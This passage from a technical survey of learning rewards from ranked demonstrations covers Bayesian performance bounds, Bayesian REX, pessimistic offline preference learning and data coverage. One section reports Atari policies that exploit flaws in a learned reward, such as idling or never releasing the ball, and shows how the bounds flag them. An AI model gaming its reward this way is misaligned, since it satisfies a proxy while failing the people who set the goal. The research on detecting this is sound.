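Kim and colleagues proved a more formal version of this negative result. Even when some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal, a reward fitted only to their ranking can give the truly optimal policy a return at least a fixed amount below the highest possible under that reward. In their counterexample, the ranking omits the comparison that would correct the reward. They also note that the 2019 condition concerns improvement over the demonstrator, whereas their theorems concern recovering the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. A learner can outperform a poor expert without recovering those rewards.

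### Bounds from a sample of possible rewards

A different approach is to consider many rewards that could explain the data and check how a policy performs under each. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to bound how far any given policy falls short of the optimum:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw a large sample of reward weights, in which weights appear more often the better they explain the demonstrations. The explanation assumes a noisily rational expert.
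2. For each sampled reward, compute the best possible return and subtract the policy's return.
3. Sort these shortfalls and read off a high percentile, moving a little further up the list to allow for the limited size of the sample.

With 1,000 independent samples, for example, the 95%-confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest shortfall. The method leaves out the worst few percent of cases, so it is less strict than a guarantee that holds for every possible reward.

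In the delivery robot example, if every division of weight between parcels and smoothness is equally likely, policy B's gain over the expert averages 1, but its 5th percentile is −1.7. The 5th percentile is 1.05 for A and 0.15 for C, so someone who wanted to be 95% sure of an improvement could choose A or C but not B. The worst-case gains under the same weights are 1 for A, 0 for C and −2 for B.

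Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain. On average, the bound on the 95th percentile exceeded the true shortfall by 0.94 after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. It was at least as large as the true shortfall in 98% of cases. A bound derived from Syed and Schapire's work was too high by 143 after one demonstration and by 48 after nine. No policy on these grids can fall short by more than 10, so that bound gave no information. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as Brown and Niekum's was after one.

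They also used the bound to rank three driving policies from one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random without hitting anyone. The table compares their bound with a worst-case bound, which is the largest difference between a policy's feature expectations and the demonstration's.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on shortfall | Bound from sampled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
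| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound rated the safest policy as the most dangerous, because its lane choice differed most from the demonstrator's. The sampled rewards took the demonstrator's actions into account. Most of these rewards penalised collisions, and the policy that tried to hit cars ranked last.

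These bounds are only as reliable as the model of the expert's errors. In another test, the expert acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds remained accurate when the learner assumed a moderately reliable expert, but when it assumed a much more reliable one, it treated the random actions as deliberate and the bounds were often too low. Brown and Niekum left how to choose this setting to future work.

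### Bounds from ranked demonstrations

Bayesian IRL has to solve the task again for every reward it considers, which would take more than ten hours per sample for an Atari game. Bayesian REX, the method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, instead scores each reward by how well it explains a ranking of the demonstrations. A neural network first learns 64 features from the demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so scoring a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. The method can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

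When the reward is linear and the learner knows the features, a ranking of very bad runs can be enough to learn a nearly perfect policy. In small grids with four known features, the demonstrators walked at random, and the learner received their runs ranked by true return. With two runs, the learned policy fell short of the optimum by 1.78 on average. With ten, the shortfall was 0.019, and with 30 it was 0.006, the same as for Bayesian IRL with 30 optimal demonstrations.

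In Atari games, the researchers used the 5th percentile of a policy's predicted return to look for policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. Their results include policies that do nothing. In Beam Rider, one such policy kept a game going for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stopped it, and in Breakout another never released the ball.

| Game | Policy | True score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more rankings |
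|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained on the true score | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | – |
| Breakout | Partly trained on the true score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

In Beam Rider, the average score under the sampled rewards was higher for doing nothing than for real play, but the scores for doing nothing varied so much that their 5th percentile was far below that of every other policy, as a user would want. The method also gave sensible results for a person who only pretended to play, moving and firing but trying not to hit anything. Both the average and the 5th percentile were lower for this run than for one by a bad but honest player.

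In Breakout, the same test would have rejected the best policy. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 401, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. But its 5th percentile was by far the lowest, below even that of the policy that never released the ball. The researchers think this probably happened because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks, so the ranking could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones.

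The researchers then added one run from each policy to the ranking, placing the first above all the demonstrations and the second below them. This corrected both predictions. But someone had to watch the first policy play and judge it better, so the original ranking had not established the improvement.

The researchers say their bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the rankings are accurate and the sampling has run long enough. If the network has missed a feature that matters, every sampled reward omits it, and the bound can be wrong even at a high confidence level.

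### What a cautious learner can guarantee

Since 2023, several papers have proved guarantees that do not depend on sampling rewards from a prior. They concern offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of comparisons. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, which T-REX also uses. They prove that optimising the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail. In one example with four actions, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

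A rarely compared action can cause this kind of failure. Suppose one action's reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, and the data include only one comparison between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse action wins that comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the best-fitting reward function gives the worse action the highest reward the model allows, and the learner always chooses it. Thousands of comparisons between other actions do not correct the mistake. T-REX also optimises the best-fitting reward without allowing for uncertainty in the fit.

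The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing a policy by a low estimate of its return. Let L(π) be an estimate that, with high probability, is no higher than the true return J(π) for any policy. The learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest L. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) = J(π) − (J(π) − L(π))

The learner therefore falls short of π by at most as much as the low estimate understates π's value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that uncertainty about other policies no longer matters. The learner can compete with any policy that the data are informative about.

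In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to general sets of rewards, including neural networks. Their algorithm keeps every reward that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference policy across these rewards. This resembles the game in MWAL, except that the comparisons determine which rewards the adversary may choose. The algorithm uses a reference policy because comparisons contain information only about differences between runs.

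If the demonstrations come from the reference, Zhan and colleagues' theorem implies that, with high probability, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator on average. This is because the learner could always have copied the reference, which would give a gain of zero under every reward.

The algorithm can also sometimes certify a strict improvement. With high probability, the true reward is among those it keeps, so the true gain is at least as large as the worst-case gain it calculates. If the worst-case gain is positive, the learner has evidence, before it runs the policy, that it will beat the demonstrator. The learner can't calculate any part of the 2019 condition in this way.

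This certificate holds only if the true reward is in the set considered, the judges follow the assumed model, and the learner knows how the environment responds. A second version of the algorithm removes the last requirement by estimating the environment from the data, which adds a term to the bound. Zhan and colleagues also note that finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, and suggest an approximation for practical use. With a large neural network, the rewards that fit a ranking of a few demonstrations would probably vary so much that any new policy would have a negative worst-case gain.

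### Coverage

How well the learner competes with a better policy depends on coverage, which measures how well the data represent that policy's behaviour. The simplest definition compares the probabilities of whole runs:

C = the largest value, over all runs, of (probability of the run under the policy) / (probability of the run in the data)

A small C means good coverage. If C = 5, no run is more than five times as common under the policy as it is in the data. If the policy can produce a run that the data never would, C is infinite. With n comparisons, Zhan and colleagues' bound has the form

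J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ κ√(c × C × M / n)

Here c is a constant and M grows with the size of the set of candidate rewards and with the confidence required. If one policy's C is 100 times another's, it needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

The factor κ increases with the range of possible returns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 150 if all returns lie between 0 and 5, and about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 10. When one run is far better than another, judges almost always choose the better one, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

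Noisy judges can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, because the share who prefer one run shows how much better it is, while a strict ranking gives only the order. This requires several judgements of the same or similar pairs, and judges whose errors follow the model.

For linear rewards, the learner can use a less demanding measure. Let d be a policy's gain over the expert in each feature, and let Σ be the average of uuᵀ over the compared pairs, where u is the difference between the two runs' features. Coverage is then

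C_lin = √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

In the delivery robot example, suppose that half the comparisons have a difference of (2, 1) and half have (1, 3). C_lin is then 1.4 for policy A, 2.7 for C and 4.6 for B. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of C_lin, so B needs about ten times as many as A for the same accuracy. If no comparison involves a difference in some feature, C_lin is infinite for any policy that changes that feature.

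This measure still allows the extrapolation that a linear reward makes possible. A policy with ten times A's gain in every feature has a C_lin of 14, so its advantage and the uncertainty about that advantage are both ten times larger than A's.

### Why a much better policy is poorly covered

When the reward has no simple form, the learner's guarantee depends on the coverage of whole runs. A policy with a finite C produces only runs that the demonstrator could also have produced. Its average return can therefore be guaranteed to exceed the demonstrator's average, but it cannot exceed the return of the best run the demonstrator could have produced.

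Large improvements also require a large C. If returns are never negative, a policy's expected return is at most C times the average return in the data. T-REX's Breakout policy scored 15 times as much as the average demonstration, so its C was at least 15. Even the best demonstration scored far less than the policy's average, so C was almost certainly far higher than 15.

Long tasks make the problem much worse. If an expert takes the best action 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 runs. At 70%, it does so about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ runs. A policy that never makes a mistake therefore has a C of at least about 38,000 in the first case and 3 × 10¹⁵ in the second.

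Individual actions are much easier to cover, since the expert in the first example takes the right one 90% of the time. Zhan and colleagues proved that covering individual actions is not always enough. When judges compare whole runs, in some tasks no method can bring the expected loss close to zero with any number of comparisons, even if the data cover every step of the best policy well. They concluded that a learner needs coverage of whole runs without further assumptions. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that requires coverage only of the target policy's states and actions, but its bound also includes constants that measure how well the comparisons identify the reward.

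The expert's data can cover even the single steps of a much better policy very poorly. For example, a player who always loses early in a game provides no data about the later stages, where a better player spends most of the game.

In such cases, a cautious learner tends to stay close to the expert. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimistic methods avoid parts of a task where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high. Bayesian REX's low bound for the best Breakout policy was an example. Caution prevents failures caused by trusting a misidentified reward, but it also rules out some of the improvements that made T-REX interesting.

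Zhu and colleagues proved that their cautious method is within a constant factor of the best possible in the worst case, so no algorithm could remove the dependence on coverage in that case. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a similar lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from comparisons of a starting policy's outputs. It also describes earlier results in which the number of samples needed is roughly the target policy's coverage, which can be exponentially large, even when the learner collects new comparisons as it improves.

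### Obtaining better coverage

Judges could compare individual actions instead of whole runs. For this kind of data, Zhan and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires coverage only of states and actions. But their model assumes judges compare the returns each action would lead to if the learner acted optimally afterwards. A judge who cannot play a game well may recognise a good result without knowing which move best prepares for it.

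Another option is to compare new behaviour. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs of actions whose difference in features is least covered by the existing comparisons. The two extra rankings in Breakout did something similar by covering the upper rows of bricks and the strategy of never releasing the ball. Each comparison requires the learner to try something the data do not yet show to be safe. That does little harm in a video game, but a robot working near people might have to practise in a simulator first, and the result would depend on how closely the simulator matched the real task.
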